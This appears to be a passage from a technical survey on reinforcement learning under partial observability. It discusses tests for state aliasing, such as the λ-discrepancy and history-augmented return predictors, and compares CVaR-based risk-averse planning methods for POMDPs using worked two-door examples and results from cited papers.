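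Restarting the simulator provides these extra returns. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) tested agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and saved up to 16 copies of the game from moments when the agent observed the same situation. From these copies, Prasad ran 2,000 continuations for each of the agent's two best actions, forcing that action first and then following the agent's usual policy. Prasad's "aliasing index" is the spread between the copies' average returns divided by the total spread.

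Forcing the action is essential when the agent is risk-averse. At $\alpha=0.25$, aliasing causes the memoryless agent at the two-door junction to always take the exit and never open a door. Its ordinary play therefore produces only returns of 2, which leaves no variance to explain.

Restarts can also go wrong without an error message. Prasad's first attempt copied the game's random number generator along with the game, so every continuation from a copy replayed the same future. Prasad concluded that all the risk the agents had predicted was spurious, and noticed the mistake only because a game with random events was behaving deterministically. In the twin task, this mistake would make each copy always return +10 or always return −4. The state would then appear to explain all the variance, because the copied generator has become part of it, as in the *PEGASUS* rewriting. Giving every restarted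 copy a new random seed prevents this.

Even a correct share is only an upper limit on what memory could remove. For example, the share is also 82% in the two-door task with an uninformative cue, where memory doesn't help.

### Adding history to the return predictor

The memory-removable spread can be estimated without the hidden state. The researcher collects complete episodes under a fixed policy and trains two models to predict the return. One receives the current observation and action, and the other also receives the earlier history. Their mean squared errors on new episodes, $\mathrm{MSE}_o$ and $\mathrm{MSE}_h$, give the fraction of the spread that history removes:

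$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_o-\mathrm{MSE}_h}{\mathrm{MSE}_o}.$$

With enough data and good models, the error for opening left falls 82%, from 48.51 to 8.82, when the cue is reliable. With an 80% cue it falls 29%, to 34.22. It doesn't fall in the twin or with an uninformative cue.

The comparison has to use episodes the models were not trained on, because long histories are often unique and a flexible model can memorise which ones ended well. The researcher should set aside whole episodes, since steps from the same episode share a hidden state and much of their return.

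The policy must also stay the same. Suppose a researcher instead compared two agents that each maximise CVaR at $\alpha=0.25$, one without memory and one that remembers a reliable cue. The agent without memory always takes the exit, so its returns have no variance. The agent with memory opens the good door and its returns have a variance of 17.64, so memory would seem to have added risk.

Comparing the agents' scores is no more reliable. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots with some of their position or velocity readings hidden. Recurrent agents with these incomplete readings often did better than memoryless agents with the full state, so some of the benefit of recurrence came from something other than recovering hidden information.

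The test's main weakness is that a poor memory model makes aliasing look like noise. If the cue appeared ten steps ago and the model receives only the last four observations, the error will not fall. A model may also receive the right history and fail to use it. In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, Gözel (2026) studied a control problem in which an agent steers one variable while a second, hidden variable disturbs it. Some agents received only the current reading, and others received the last 32, enough to estimate the hidden variable. In one set of runs, the extra readings barely lowered the median cost, from 0.3175 to 0.3165.

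Using past readings can lower the cost in this problem from 0.2196, for the best memoryless policy, to 0.1989, for an ideal controller that uses all of them. But someone who compared only the trained agents would have concluded that past readings were useless. Gözel points out that an agent can receive past readings as input without using them.

A positive control guards against this error. The researcher hides a variable that is known to matter and checks whether the history model recovers it. If the model doesn't, its lack of improvement on the original problem is only weak evidence against aliasing.

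### Predicting the next observation instead

Several related methods ask whether history helps predict the next observation instead of the return. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, does this in two stages:

1. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action.
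2. Two linear models try to predict the forest's errors. One uses the same inputs, and the other also uses the two preceding observations and actions. The score is the fraction by which history lowers the error on later data, with negative values set to zero.

Mysore tried the score on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The score was zero when all variables were visible and 0.42 when the two velocities were hidden. With the velocities hidden, a memoryless policy earned an average reward of 43, compared with 500 for a policy that also received the two previous observations. But the score was only 0.002 with the same velocities hidden when the data came from a random policy, so it depends heavily on which policy collected the data.

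In a larger test, Mysore added noise that carried over from one observation to the next, across 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm. The score should have risen as the noise became more persistent, but it rose in only seven combinations and fell in eight. Mysore attributes this to the random forest learning the noise pattern in simpler tasks, which left nothing for history to explain.

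A test based on predicting observations can also miss the aliasing that matters for risk. In the two-door task, the cue always leads to the junction, and the episode ends when the agent opens a door. History doesn't help predict the next observation, so Mysore's score would be zero, even though a reliable cue removes 82% of the spread in returns. Including the reward among the predicted quantities would fix the problem in this example.

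Statisticians have developed formal tests of the Markov property. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) introduces one with guarantees on its validity, but Mysore notes that it gives a yes-or-no answer and doesn't measure how severe a violation is. According to *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the Markov property amounts to a series of independence conditions, one for each time lag, which are hard to test when observations contain many continuous variables. A rejection would show that history helps predict some part of the future, but that part may have no effect on the return.

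### The λ-discrepancy

Allen and colleagues propose a test that needs neither the hidden state nor a memory model. It uses the error that one-step learning makes at aliased observations, and compares two estimates of the same policy's value. Both come from TD($\lambda$), which blends the methods between one-step and Monte Carlo learning. Here $\lambda$ is a blending weight between 0 and 1, not the learning rate for which the letter stood earlier. If $G_t^{(n)}$ counts $n$ actual rewards and then adds the current estimate for the situation reached, the learning target is

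$$G_t^\lambda=(1-\lambda)\sum_{n\ge 1}\lambda^{n-1}G_t^{(n)}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ this is one-step learning, and at $\lambda=1$ it is Monte Carlo estimation. The λ-discrepancy is the size of the difference between the estimates at two values of $\lambda$:

$$\Lambda=\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(Q^{\lambda_1}(o,a)-Q^{\lambda_2}(o,a))^2\big]\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $Q(o,a)$ is the estimated return from taking action $a$ at observation $o$, and the average runs over the observations and actions that occur under the policy. Other weightings are possible.

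Under the policy that always opens left, Monte Carlo estimation gives 8.6 after a reliable cue "left" and one-step learning gives 2.3, a gap of 6.3. After "right", the estimates are −4 and 2.3, a gap of the same size. At the junction, both methods give 2.3. Half the steps have a gap, so $\Lambda=\sqrt{39.69/2}$, or about 4.45. In the twin, both methods give 2.3 everywhere, so $\Lambda=0$.

The table compares the three tests for this policy.

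| Task | Variance explained by state | Variance removed by history | Gap at the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors, cue always right | 82% | 82% | 6.3 |
| Two doors, cue right 80% of the time | 82% | 29% | 3.78 |
| Two doors, cue right 50% of the time | 82% | 0% | 0 |
| Twin | 0% | 0% | 0 |

In each row, the squared gap at the cue equals the memory-removable spread. This equality is specific to the two-door task, where the one-step estimate after either cue is the average over both cues. In general, $\Lambda$ indicates aliasing but does not measure it in units of variance.

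Allen and colleagues give a formula that explains where the gap comes from:

$$Q^\lambda=W\big(I-\gamma TK^\lambda\big)^{-1}R,\qquad K^\lambda=\lambda\,\Pi+(1-\lambda)\,\Phi W^{\Pi}.$$

$R$ and $T$ contain the rewards and transitions of the hidden states, and $W$ averages over the hidden states that share an observation. $\Pi$ gives the probabilities of the next action in the true hidden state, whereas $\Phi W^{\Pi}$ first replaces that state with a random one that has the same observation. TD($\lambda$) therefore learns the values of an environment that keeps its hidden state with probability $\lambda$ at each step and otherwise replaces it in this way. At $\lambda=0$, this environment is the effective MDP.

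In the two-door task, the good door stays put with probability $\lambda$ on the way from the cue to the junction, so the estimate after "left" is $2.3+6.3\lambda$. If the junction were 100 steps from the cue, the estimate would be $2.3+6.3\lambda^{100}$, and the estimates for $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=0.95$ would differ by only 0.04. So the larger $\lambda$ has to be close enough to 1 to span the delay between the informative observation and the reward.

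### Policies and environments without a gap

The formula leads to two theorems. One is that $K^\lambda$ is the same for two different values of $\lambda$ if and only if each observation comes from exactly one hidden state, because only then does the redraw change nothing. The λ-discrepancy is therefore zero for every policy in an environment without aliasing.

The other theorem shows that if any memoryless policy has a nonzero λ-discrepancy in a given environment, then almost all of them do. The exceptions have measure zero, so a policy with randomly drawn action probabilities would have no chance of being one of them. The proof relies on the λ-discrepancy being an analytic function of the action probabilities, because such functions are zero either everywhere or almost nowhere.

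Choosing a door at random is one of these exceptional policies. If the agent opens left with probability $l$, opens right with probability $r$, and otherwise takes the exit, the gap after "left" is $6.3(l-r)$, which is zero whenever $l=r$.

These exceptions are mathematically rare, but a risk-averse agent is likely to learn one. At $\alpha=0.25$, the memoryless agent always takes the exit, so $l=r=0$ and there is no gap. Adding occasional uniformly random actions doesn't help, because $l$ and $r$ remain equal. The test has to use a policy that prefers one door, even if the agent would never adopt that policy.

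In other environments the gap is zero for every policy. A zero gap is correct when aliased states always occur in fixed proportions, as they do with an uninformative cue, because the problem is then equivalent to a fully observed one.

Parity Check, a small environment from Allen and colleagues, is a true counterexample. The agent sees red or blue, then pink or cyan, and then reaches a white junction. Going up is correct if the colours belong to the same family, red with pink or blue with cyan, and going down is correct otherwise. The four combinations are equally likely. Neither colour alone predicts the correct direction, so under every memoryless policy the expected return is zero at every observation, and so are both value estimates. An agent that remembered both colours could always choose correctly. A return predictor that only added up the effects of the two colours would also fail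 to detect this benefit of memory.

If the test finds no gap despite hidden states, giving the agent a small random memory can reveal one. Allen and colleagues added one bit that changed according to a randomly chosen rule, and almost any rule worked. Adjusting the rule to reduce the gap then gave the agent a useful memory, while training without memory did no better than acting at random. Small changes to the environment, such as making the starting states unequally likely, also produced a gap. In a fully observed environment, a random memory would leave the gap at zero.

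### Experiments with the λ-discrepancy

Allen and colleagues first checked whether the gap grows with the amount of aliasing. In their T-maze, the maze with the coloured starting square, they gradually varied the observations from a unique label for every state to full aliasing. The policy went up at the junction two thirds of the time and down one third. The gap was zero with unique labels and grew as they added aliasing in the corridor, at the junction or in both. If the policy had gone up and down equally often, the test would have missed aliasing at the junction alone.

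Next, they used the gap to learn what to remember in seven small problems, including the T-maze. For each problem, they generated 100 random policies and kept the one with the largest gap. They adjusted a memory rule to shrink that gap, then trained a new policy to use the memory. The new policies earned higher returns than policies trained without memory, and larger memories generally helped more. But they calculated the gap exactly from the known environment, so this experiment doesn't show that an agent could estimate it from experience.

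A third experiment did use experience. Allen and colleagues started with recurrent PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm combined with a recurrent network. They attached two critics to the network's memory, trained them with different values of $\lambda$, and added the squared difference between their predictions to the training loss. To reduce this added term, the network has to store information that makes the critics' predictions agree.

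The experiments included four larger problems. In Battleship, the agent fired at hidden ships on a 10 × 10 grid and learned only whether its last shot had hit. In PacMan, it could sense adjacent walls, nearby food, and ghosts that were nearby or in its line of sight, but not the rest of the maze. The other two were versions of RockSample, with 11 rocks on an 11 × 11 grid and 15 rocks on a 15 × 15 grid. Over 30 runs of each method, the agent with the extra loss learned faster and reached higher returns than recurrent PPO and memoryless PPO on all four problems.

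The larger RockSample problem resembles the two-door task. The agent gets +10 for collecting a good rock, −10 for collecting a bad one, and +10 for leaving the grid. It can check a rock from a distance with a sensor that is less reliable at longer range. A rock that the sensor has reported as bad looks the same as an unchecked one, so the agent has to remember which rocks it has checked. Both baselines quickly learned to leave for +10 and never improved, while the agent with the extra loss went on to collect rocks.

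Risk aversion did not cause the baselines to leave, since all these agents maximised mean returns. Half the rocks are bad on average, so collecting one without information is worth nothing, and leaving early is sensible for an agent that can't use its checks. The experiment shows that the gap can help an agent learn memory, but not how much of a return's variance came from aliasing.

The search for good settings included agents with two critics but without the extra loss that penalizes their disagreement. These agents never performed best, so the second critic alone does not explain the new method's advantage. But the extra loss may not explain all of it either, because the search tried up to 400 combinations of settings for the new method and only 20 for recurrent PPO, giving the new method more chances to find a good one. On the seven small problems, recurrent PPO was already close to optimal,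 and the extra loss made little difference.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) supports the underlying mechanism with an example of two rooms, one with a treasure and one with a tiger. The rooms look different from outside but are both dark inside, so one-step learning gives the two entrances the same value. The paper calls the distance between the one-step estimate and the true value "aliasing bias", which is the λ-discrepancy with $\lambda_1=0$ and $\lambda_2=1$.

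Gözel calculated the policy that a memoryless agent would settle on in a control problem and found that it depends strongly on $\lambda$. Up to about $\lambda=0.95$, the policy's cost is roughly a third higher than that of the best memoryless policy, but at $\lambda=0.99$ it is less than 2% higher. The change occurs when the learning target counts actual costs for about two to three times as long as the hidden variable's influence typically lasts. An agent trained at $\lambda=0.95$ can therefore be misled almost as badly as one trained at $\lambda=0$, so the two $\lambda$ values compared in the λ-discrepancy should be far apart.

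### Comparing whole return distributions

As described so far, all three tests compare mean returns. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) similarly defines aliasing error to be zero exactly when the observation determines the mean of the learning target. That definition suits a risk-neutral agent, but a risk-averse agent also needs to distinguish states whose returns have the same mean but different tails.

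Suppose a single door is steady or wild with equal probability, and the cue shows which. The steady door always gives a reward of 3. The wild one gives +10 or −4 with equal probability, so its mean is also 3. The state explains none of the variance, history doesn't reduce the squared error, and the λ-discrepancy is zero for every policy. Yet at $\alpha=0.25$, a memoryless agent assigns the door a CVaR of −4 and takes the exit, which gives 2. An agent that remembers the cue opens the door when it is steady and gets 3.

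Changing the loss adapts the added-history test to this case. The quantile loss at level $\alpha$ can be written as $\alpha(z-q)+(q-z)_+$. Choosing $q$ to minimise its average gives, by the threshold form of CVaR,

$$\min_q\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_\alpha(G-q)\big]=\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[G]-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)\big).$$

Adding history doesn't change the overall mean return, so the average rise in CVaR equals the fall in the loss on new episodes divided by $\alpha$. For the steady and wild doors at $\alpha=0.25$, the loss falls from 1.75 to 0.875. Dividing this fall of 0.875 by 0.25 gives 3.5, which matches the rise in average CVaR from −4 to −0.5.

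History can also reduce the squared error without reducing the quantile loss. With an 80% cue in the original two-door task, the squared error falls by 29% but the quantile loss at $\alpha=0.2$ is unchanged. An agent with that level of caution would gain nothing from remembering the cue, so the test should use the agent's own $\alpha$.

Allen and colleagues define the λ-discrepancy only for means. A distributional version would compare the return distributions from one-step and Monte Carlo learning. After the "steady" cue, Monte Carlo estimation gives a return of 3 with certainty, while one-step learning still includes the wild door's −4 and +10. *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (2023) tests whether the past changes any probability of the next value once the present value is known. This covers whole distributions, but of the next observation rather than the return.

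Prasad compared whole return distributions to check whether the risks that critics predict are real. The audit looked for situations in which a critic predicted that each of its two best actions was better than the other at some quantile, so a cautious agent and a risk-neutral one might choose differently. Prasad then compared these predicted trade-offs with returns from the restarted games. Across three kinds of distributional critic, the simulated returns contradicted 40 to 95% of the strongest predictions.

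Such comparisons are difficult because even two samples from the same distribution differ by chance. With 200 continuations per action, two thirds of the trade-offs had passed a fixed threshold, but all of these were noise. Prasad therefore increased the number to 2,000 and measured how much two halves of the same action's returns differed by chance. As a positive control, Prasad built a corridor with visible gambles of known size, where the same procedure confirmed 143 of 147 predictions.

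Aliasing did not explain the false predictions. When the aliasing index was low, simulated returns contradicted 80% of one kind of critic's strongest predictions in Breakout and 91% in Asterix. In some of the Breakout cases, the player had already lost the ball and all 2,000 continuations gave the same return. There was neither outcome noise nor aliasing spread, but the critic still predicted a wide range of returns. Tests for aliasing should therefore use the returns that actually followed, because a critic's predicted spread may come from learning errors.

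## Belief states and where the risk measure is applied

An agent benefits from knowing that history would help only if it can use that history to make a better decision. Ideally, it does this by keeping an exact belief state, which retains everything in the history that bears on the hidden state and so removes all of the memory-removable spread. This leaves the outcome noise and whatever uncertainty the history can't resolve. When the cue is right 80% of the time, these together make up 71% of the variance of opening left.

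### How sure the agent has to be

Let $b$ be the agent's probability that the left door is good. Opening it wins with probability $0.9b$, so the mean return is

$$10\times 0.9b-4\,(1-0.9b)=12.6b-4.$$

This is higher than the exit's 2 when $b$ is above 6/12.6, or about 0.476. One of the two doors always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a risk-neutral agent opens the more likely door whatever it believes and never takes the exit.

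An agent that maximises CVaR at $\alpha=0.25$ needs to be much surer. The door loses with probability $1-0.9b$. If this is at most 0.25, the CVaR is

$$10-\frac{14\,(1-0.9b)}{0.25}=50.4b-46,$$

which is above 2 when $b$ exceeds 48/50.4, or about 0.952. When $b$ is below 0.833, losses fill the whole worst quarter and the CVaR is −4. For other levels of caution, the required belief is $(1-4\alpha/7)/0.9$. It reaches 1 at $\alpha=0.175$, the threshold already found for a reliable cue.

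A single cue that is right 80% of the time gives a belief of 0.8. A second independent cue that agrees raises it to 0.941, which is still too low, and a third raises it to 0.985. The high threshold also makes the agent sensitive to errors in its model. If it wrongly thinks that an 80% cue is right 97% of the time, it opens the matching door, loses in 28% of episodes and has a true CVaR of −4. The same error would not harm a risk-neutral agent, because it would have opened that door anyway.

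### Paying to look again

Suppose the agent reaches the junction without having seen the cue, so that $b=0.5$. For a cost of 1, it can walk back, read a reliable cue and return. If it then opens the matching door, it ends up with 9 in 90% of episodes and −5 in the rest. At $\alpha=0.25$ the CVaR is

$$\frac{0.10\times(-5)+0.15\times 9}{0.25}=3.4,$$

compared with 2 for leaving at once, so looking pays.

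Reading the sign helps only if the agent still remembers what it showed when choosing a door. To a memoryless agent, the junction looks the same when it returns as it did before. If its rule there is to read the sign again, it will walk back and forth forever. Acting at random some of the time can break the cycle, but its choice of door is still unrelated to what the sign showed, and the best it can do after one look is to take the exit for a total of 1. Such an agent would correctly learn from its returns that reading the sign is a waste of effort.

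More caution doesn't always make information more valuable. The reliable cue is worth 6.3 to a risk-neutral agent, because it raises the agent's mean return from 2.3 to 8.6. It is worth 2.4 to an agent at $\alpha=0.25$ and nothing at $\alpha=0.1$, where the agent would take the exit whatever the cue showed. An 80% cue is worth its deduction of 1 from the return to the risk-neutral agent, but it is useless to the agent at $\alpha=0.25$, which would still take the exit at a belief of 0.8. Three such readings that agreed would raise the CVaR of the matching door to 3.6, only 1.6 more than the exit's return, but the deductions would total 3.

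### Planning with a return distribution for each hidden state

To find such policies in larger problems, a planner has to calculate the value of each plan at each belief. A plan specifies what to do after each possible observation, and a classical POMDP planner stores the plan's expected return for each hidden state. In the two-door task, opening left has the pair (8.6, −4), opening right has (−4, 8.6) and the exit has (2, 2). A plan's value at a belief is the average of these returns, weighted by the belief. Point-based value iteration improves the stored plans step by step, but only at a chosen set of beliefs.

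Preuett, Zhang and Ahmad (2025), in *Provable Distributional Value Iteration under Partial Observability*, which they revised in 2026, replace each of these numbers with a whole return distribution, which gives the belief-weighted mixture described earlier. One update at a belief works as follows:

1. For each action, each possible next observation and each stored plan, the planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted returns of the plan. It weights each result by the probability of reaching the next state and receiving that observation.
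2. It rounds the results to a fixed grid of returns, as C51 does.
3. For each observation, it keeps the plan with the highest expected return, then adds the observations' distributions together.
4. It keeps the action whose combined distribution has the highest expected return.

To evaluate looking again, the update pairs the observation "left" with the plan of opening left, and "right" with opening right. The result is 9 with probability 0.9 and −5 otherwise in both hidden states, so it doesn't depend on the agent's current belief. A risk-neutral agent should look again rather than open the likelier door whenever its belief in that door is below 0.921, and an agent at $\alpha=0.25$ should do so whenever its belief is below 0.980. When looking again is an option, neither agent ever takes the exit.

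The planner would find only the risk-neutral rule, because it selects plans by their means. Using CVaR in the third step would not be a safe fix, because the planner would choose the best continuation separately after each observation, and Hau and colleagues showed that such decompositions can fail for static CVaR.

Preuett and colleagues prove that the updates converge to the correct return distribution for a fixed policy, and to that of the optimal policy if there is only one. If there are several optimal policies, two plans could have the same mean but different distributions, and the prediction could keep switching between them. They also prove that a finite set of these distribution-valued plans is enough for a risk-neutral agent.

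The experiments are also risk-neutral, and test only whether the new planner agrees with the old one. In one, an agent fetched a key to open a locked door on a 5 × 5 grid. Preuett and colleagues gave the agent perfect sensors and a known starting state, and each of the ten beliefs assigned probability 1 to a single state, so nothing was hidden. The other experiment had two states and a sensor that was right 60% of the time. Both planners needed the same number of iterations, 11 on the grid and 789 in the two-state problem, but on the grid the new distributional planner took 55 seconds and the old one took 0.014. Their values differed by less than 0.03%. This comparison used only the means of the distributions, so it doesn't test whether the tails are right.

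The distinction matters because, in one version of the convergence proof, Preuett and colleagues replace the reward with its average over the belief. The mean return stays the same, but at a belief of 0.5 a gamble between +10 and −4 becomes a certain reward of 2.3. A risk-averse planner that uses the averaged reward therefore can't account for the risk in the gamble.

### Four places to apply CVaR

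*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, by Yaacov Pariente and Vadim Indelman, compares three ways to build CVaR into planning with beliefs. CVaR of the realised return, the measure used so far for the two-door task, makes a fourth. Write $r(s,a)$ for the average reward of an action in hidden state $s$, and $\bar r(b,a)$ for the average of $r(s,a)$ over the belief. In terms of rewards instead of costs, the four are

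$$\begin{aligned}
\text{averaged total:}\quad & \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big[\sum_k\gamma^k\,\bar r(b_k,a_k)\Big]\\
\text{next belief:}\quad & V(b)=\bar r(b,a)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V(b')\big]\\
\text{current state:}\quad & V(b)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[r(s,a)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(b')\big]\\
\text{realised return:}\quad & \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big[\sum_k\gamma^k\,r_k\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

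where $r_k$ is the reward the agent actually receives. In the current-state version, the CVaR runs over the hidden states that the belief considers possible. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, use the averaged total, and speed up its calculation with a simpler model that can rule out bad actions early. The next-belief version is iterated CVaR, another name for nested CVaR.

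The table gives the value of opening the left door at $\alpha=0.25$, when the agent's belief is 0.5 and when it is certain that the door is good.

| CVaR applied to | Belief 0.5 | Certain | Responds to hidden state | Responds to outcome noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged total | 2.3 | 8.6 | No | No |
| Next belief | 2.3 | 8.6 | No | No |
| Current state | −4 | 8.6 | Yes | No |
| Realised return | −4 | 4.4 | Yes | Yes |

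The episode ends when the door opens, so there is no later belief to vary, and both the averaged total and iterated CVaR reduce to the mean. An agent using either would open a door at a belief of 0.5 no matter how small $\alpha$ is, although it would lose in 55% of episodes. An agent using current-state CVaR takes the exit when uncertain, but this measure doesn't account for the good door's 10% chance of losing. At $\alpha=0.1$ the agent values a door it knows to be good at 8.6, although the CVaR of the realised return is −4.

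The twin task shows the difference between the last two measures more clearly. It has no hidden state, so current-state CVaR gives each door its mean of 2.3 and the agent opens one. In the two-door task, the same agent at a belief of 0.5 takes the exit, although the payments have the same odds. The agent's choice also depends on how the modeller describes the state. If the state includes the random number that decides whether a door pays, as in the *PEGASUS* rewriting, current-state CVaR gives −4 in the twin as well. The CVaR of the realised return is −4 under either description.

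The timing of the reward changes every measure here except the CVaR of the realised return. Suppose that opening a door first shows the agent whether it has won, and the reward arrives one step later. The agent then knows at the next step whether it has won, so iterated CVaR and the averaged total both give −4 at a belief of 0.5 and 4.4 for a door known to be good. Current-state CVaR moves in the opposite direction, to 2.3 and 8.6, because no uncertainty about the hidden state remains when the reward arrives.

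Iterated CVaR and the averaged total do respond to uncertainty about what the agent will learn. Consider an agent that always opens left and evaluates this policy before it sees a reliable cue. Its average reward will be 8.6 after the cue "left" and −4 after "right", so both measures give −4 at $\alpha=0.25$. If the cue is uninformative, both give 2.3, even though the actual payments have the same distribution in both cases. Here the measures capture the memory-removable spread because they are applied before the history removes it.

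### What the planners guarantee and how they perform

Planners for larger problems usually approximate a belief with particles, a set of weighted sampled states, and simulate possible futures from them. Current-state CVaR has a practical advantage here because the planner can calculate it directly from the particles and then average over future beliefs as usual. Any planner that minimises expected cost can adopt it by changing only the cost calculation. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* proves that the error from sampling futures has a bound that doesn't depend on $\alpha$. The bound on the error from using particles instead of the exact belief contains a single factor of $1/\alpha$.

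Iterated CVaR pays a higher price for caution. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, bound its sampling error by an expression that includes the factor

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{n-k}{\alpha^k},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps remaining. Over ten steps, this factor is 55 for a risk-neutral planner and about 1.2 billion at $\alpha=0.1$. It is a worst-case limit and says little about typical errors, but it shows how taking the worst tenth at every step magnifies a mistake in the tail.

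Pariente and Indelman adapted two standard planners, POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, to iterated CVaR and ran each version for 200 episodes. In LaserTag, an agent chases a target using noisy range readings. In LightDark, it navigates using position readings whose accuracy depends on where it is. At $\alpha=0.1$, the iterated CVaR of the cost fell by 17% and 37% in LaserTag, and by 35% and 51% in LightDark. They estimated this score from five sampled beliefs per step over three steps, so the "worst tenth" at each step was the worst of five. The score is also what the adapted planners optimise.

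The comparison with current-state CVaR uses a more independent measure of safety, the number of dangerous encounters per episode. It covers four tasks with 500 episodes per planner, again at $\alpha=0.1$.

| Task and base planner | Expected cost | Iterated CVaR | Current-state CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark, PFT-DPW | 2.16 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| LightDark, POMCPOW | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Pushing an object, PFT-DPW | 2.83 | 3.60 | 1.78 |
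| Pushing an object, POMCPOW | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| LaserTag, PFT-DPW | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.14 |
| LaserTag, POMCPOW | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| PacMan, PFT-DPW | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| PacMan, POMCPOW | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Current-state CVaR reduced danger in every task, but sometimes made the agent much less successful. In the pushing task, where the agent had to steer an object past an obstacle, the expected-cost planners reached the goal in 68% and 64% of episodes, and the current-state planners in only 27% and 33%. The paper attributes this to the chosen $\alpha$, since the way to the goal leads close to the obstacle. It also reports that current-state CVaR gave the best static CVaR in every task, but in its own figures, iterated CVaR did better with POMCPOW in three of the four.

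The experiments show less about hidden states than the method's rationale suggests. In LaserTag, each step in a danger area gives a reward of +10 with probability 0.9 and −90 otherwise, an average of zero. An agent there that is certain of its state has a current-state CVaR of zero by the formula, so it has no reason to leave. According to the paper, CVaR captures the −90 rewards, but it can do so only if the planner draws a separate random reward for each particle, and the CVaR then covers outcome noise as well. The other three tasks also have random penalties, so the large fall in dangerous encounters can't be attributed to caution about the hidden state alone. The results also don't show what a belief adds to a memoryless agent, because every planner kept a belief.

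Pariente and Indelman acknowledge that a step-by-step measure may underestimate the risk of a whole episode when costs are correlated over time. The delayed payment at the door is a simple example. The measure can also overestimate risk. Suppose a cost of 1 falls on the first step in one hidden state and on the second step in the other, the two states are equally likely, and the agent learns nothing between the steps. The total cost is always 1, but at $\alpha=0.25$ the current-state CVaR is 1 at each step, which adds up to 2.

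Such a planner is also harder to check from a simulator's records, because they contain states and actions but not beliefs. The paper gives limits that can be computed from the records alone. At each step, the average current-state CVaR lies between the mean cost and the CVaR of the cost across all episodes. The upper limit follows from the same inequality that makes the CVaR of an aliased observation too pessimistic on average. The two limits are equal only when the agent's belief leaves no doubt about its cost.

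### Why the belief alone is not enough

Of the four measures, only CVaR of the realised return depends solely on what the agent receives, but it is harder to plan for. A risk-neutral agent can forget its past rewards, since they add the same amount to its expected total whatever it does next, but a risk-averse agent needs a running total of them, as it does under static CVaR even when no state is hidden. If the risk-averse agent can't see its rewards, that total may depend on the hidden state.

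A variant of the two-door task shows the problem. The good door now always gives a reward of 4 and the bad door gives 0, and the doors keep their positions throughout the episode. A coin toss decides which door is opened first for the agent. The agent learns which door was opened but not the reward it received. It then either opens a door itself or takes an exit with a reward of 1.5, and it learns its total reward only at the end.

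After the first opening, the agent still gives each door a probability of 0.5. If it opened the left door first, opening the right one guarantees a total of 4, since exactly one of the two pays. Opening left again gives a total of 8 or nothing, with a CVaR of 0 at $\alpha=0.25$, and the exit gives a total of 5.5 or 1.5, with a CVaR of 1.5. If the agent opened the right door first, the safe choice is to open left. The belief and the odds of having already earned 4 are the same in both cases, but the best action differs. The agent therefore needs to know the joint distribution of its past earnings and the hidden state.

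None of the other measures captures this hedge. The averaged total and iterated CVaR both count each opening as a certain 2, so the doors are equal under either measure. Under current-state CVaR, either door is worth 0, so the agent takes the exit.

*Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2015) proves that the joint distribution of the hidden state and the accumulated cost is enough to choose optimal actions. The agent minimises the expected value of $U(C)$, where $C$ is the total cost and $U$ is an increasing function. If $U$ curves upwards, large costs count disproportionately and the agent is risk-averse. CVaR leads to the same kind of problem, because for a fixed threshold $\eta$ the agent minimises the average amount by which $C$ exceeds $\eta$, which also depends on the total cost.

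Write $\mu(s,C)$ for the probability that the hidden state is $s$ and the accumulated cost is $C$. In a finite problem without discounting, the agent updates it after action $a$ and observation $o$ by

$$\mu'(s',C')\propto p(o\mid s',a)\sum_s p(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu\big(s,\,C'-c(s,a)\big),$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the cost of the step. This is the ordinary belief update, except that each possible state carries its own running total. With discounting, the agent must also keep track of how far the discount has progressed. Bäuerle and Rieder prove that, under some continuity conditions, an optimal policy exists that uses only this distribution and what the agent currently observes.

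In their example, someone selling a house receives one offer after another without knowing the distribution the offers come from. The cost of waiting depends on the same unknown factor, and the seller can't observe that cost either. Each new offer is therefore evidence about both future offers and how much the wait has already cost. The best rule is to accept any offer above a reservation level, which changes with the joint distribution.

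The problem is much simpler when the cost doesn't depend on the hidden state, because the agent can then calculate its running total and needs only that number and the ordinary belief. For example, looking again at the two-door junction costs 1 whichever door is good, so the agent knows what it has paid. *Multivariate Utility Optimization* (Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer, 2019) describes a common workaround for other problems, which is to assume that the agent can observe its costs. This would completely change the variant with unseen payments, because the agent could tell from the first payment which door is good and would then open that door for a total of 4 or 8.

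An exponential utility also makes the problem simpler, even with hidden costs. If $U(C)=e^{\kappa C}/\kappa$ with $\kappa>0$, then past and future costs separate, since $e^{\kappa(C+c)}=e^{\kappa C}e^{\kappa c}$. The agent can fold the past into its weights on the hidden states:

$$\hat b(s)\propto\sum_C e^{\kappa C}\mu(s,C).$$

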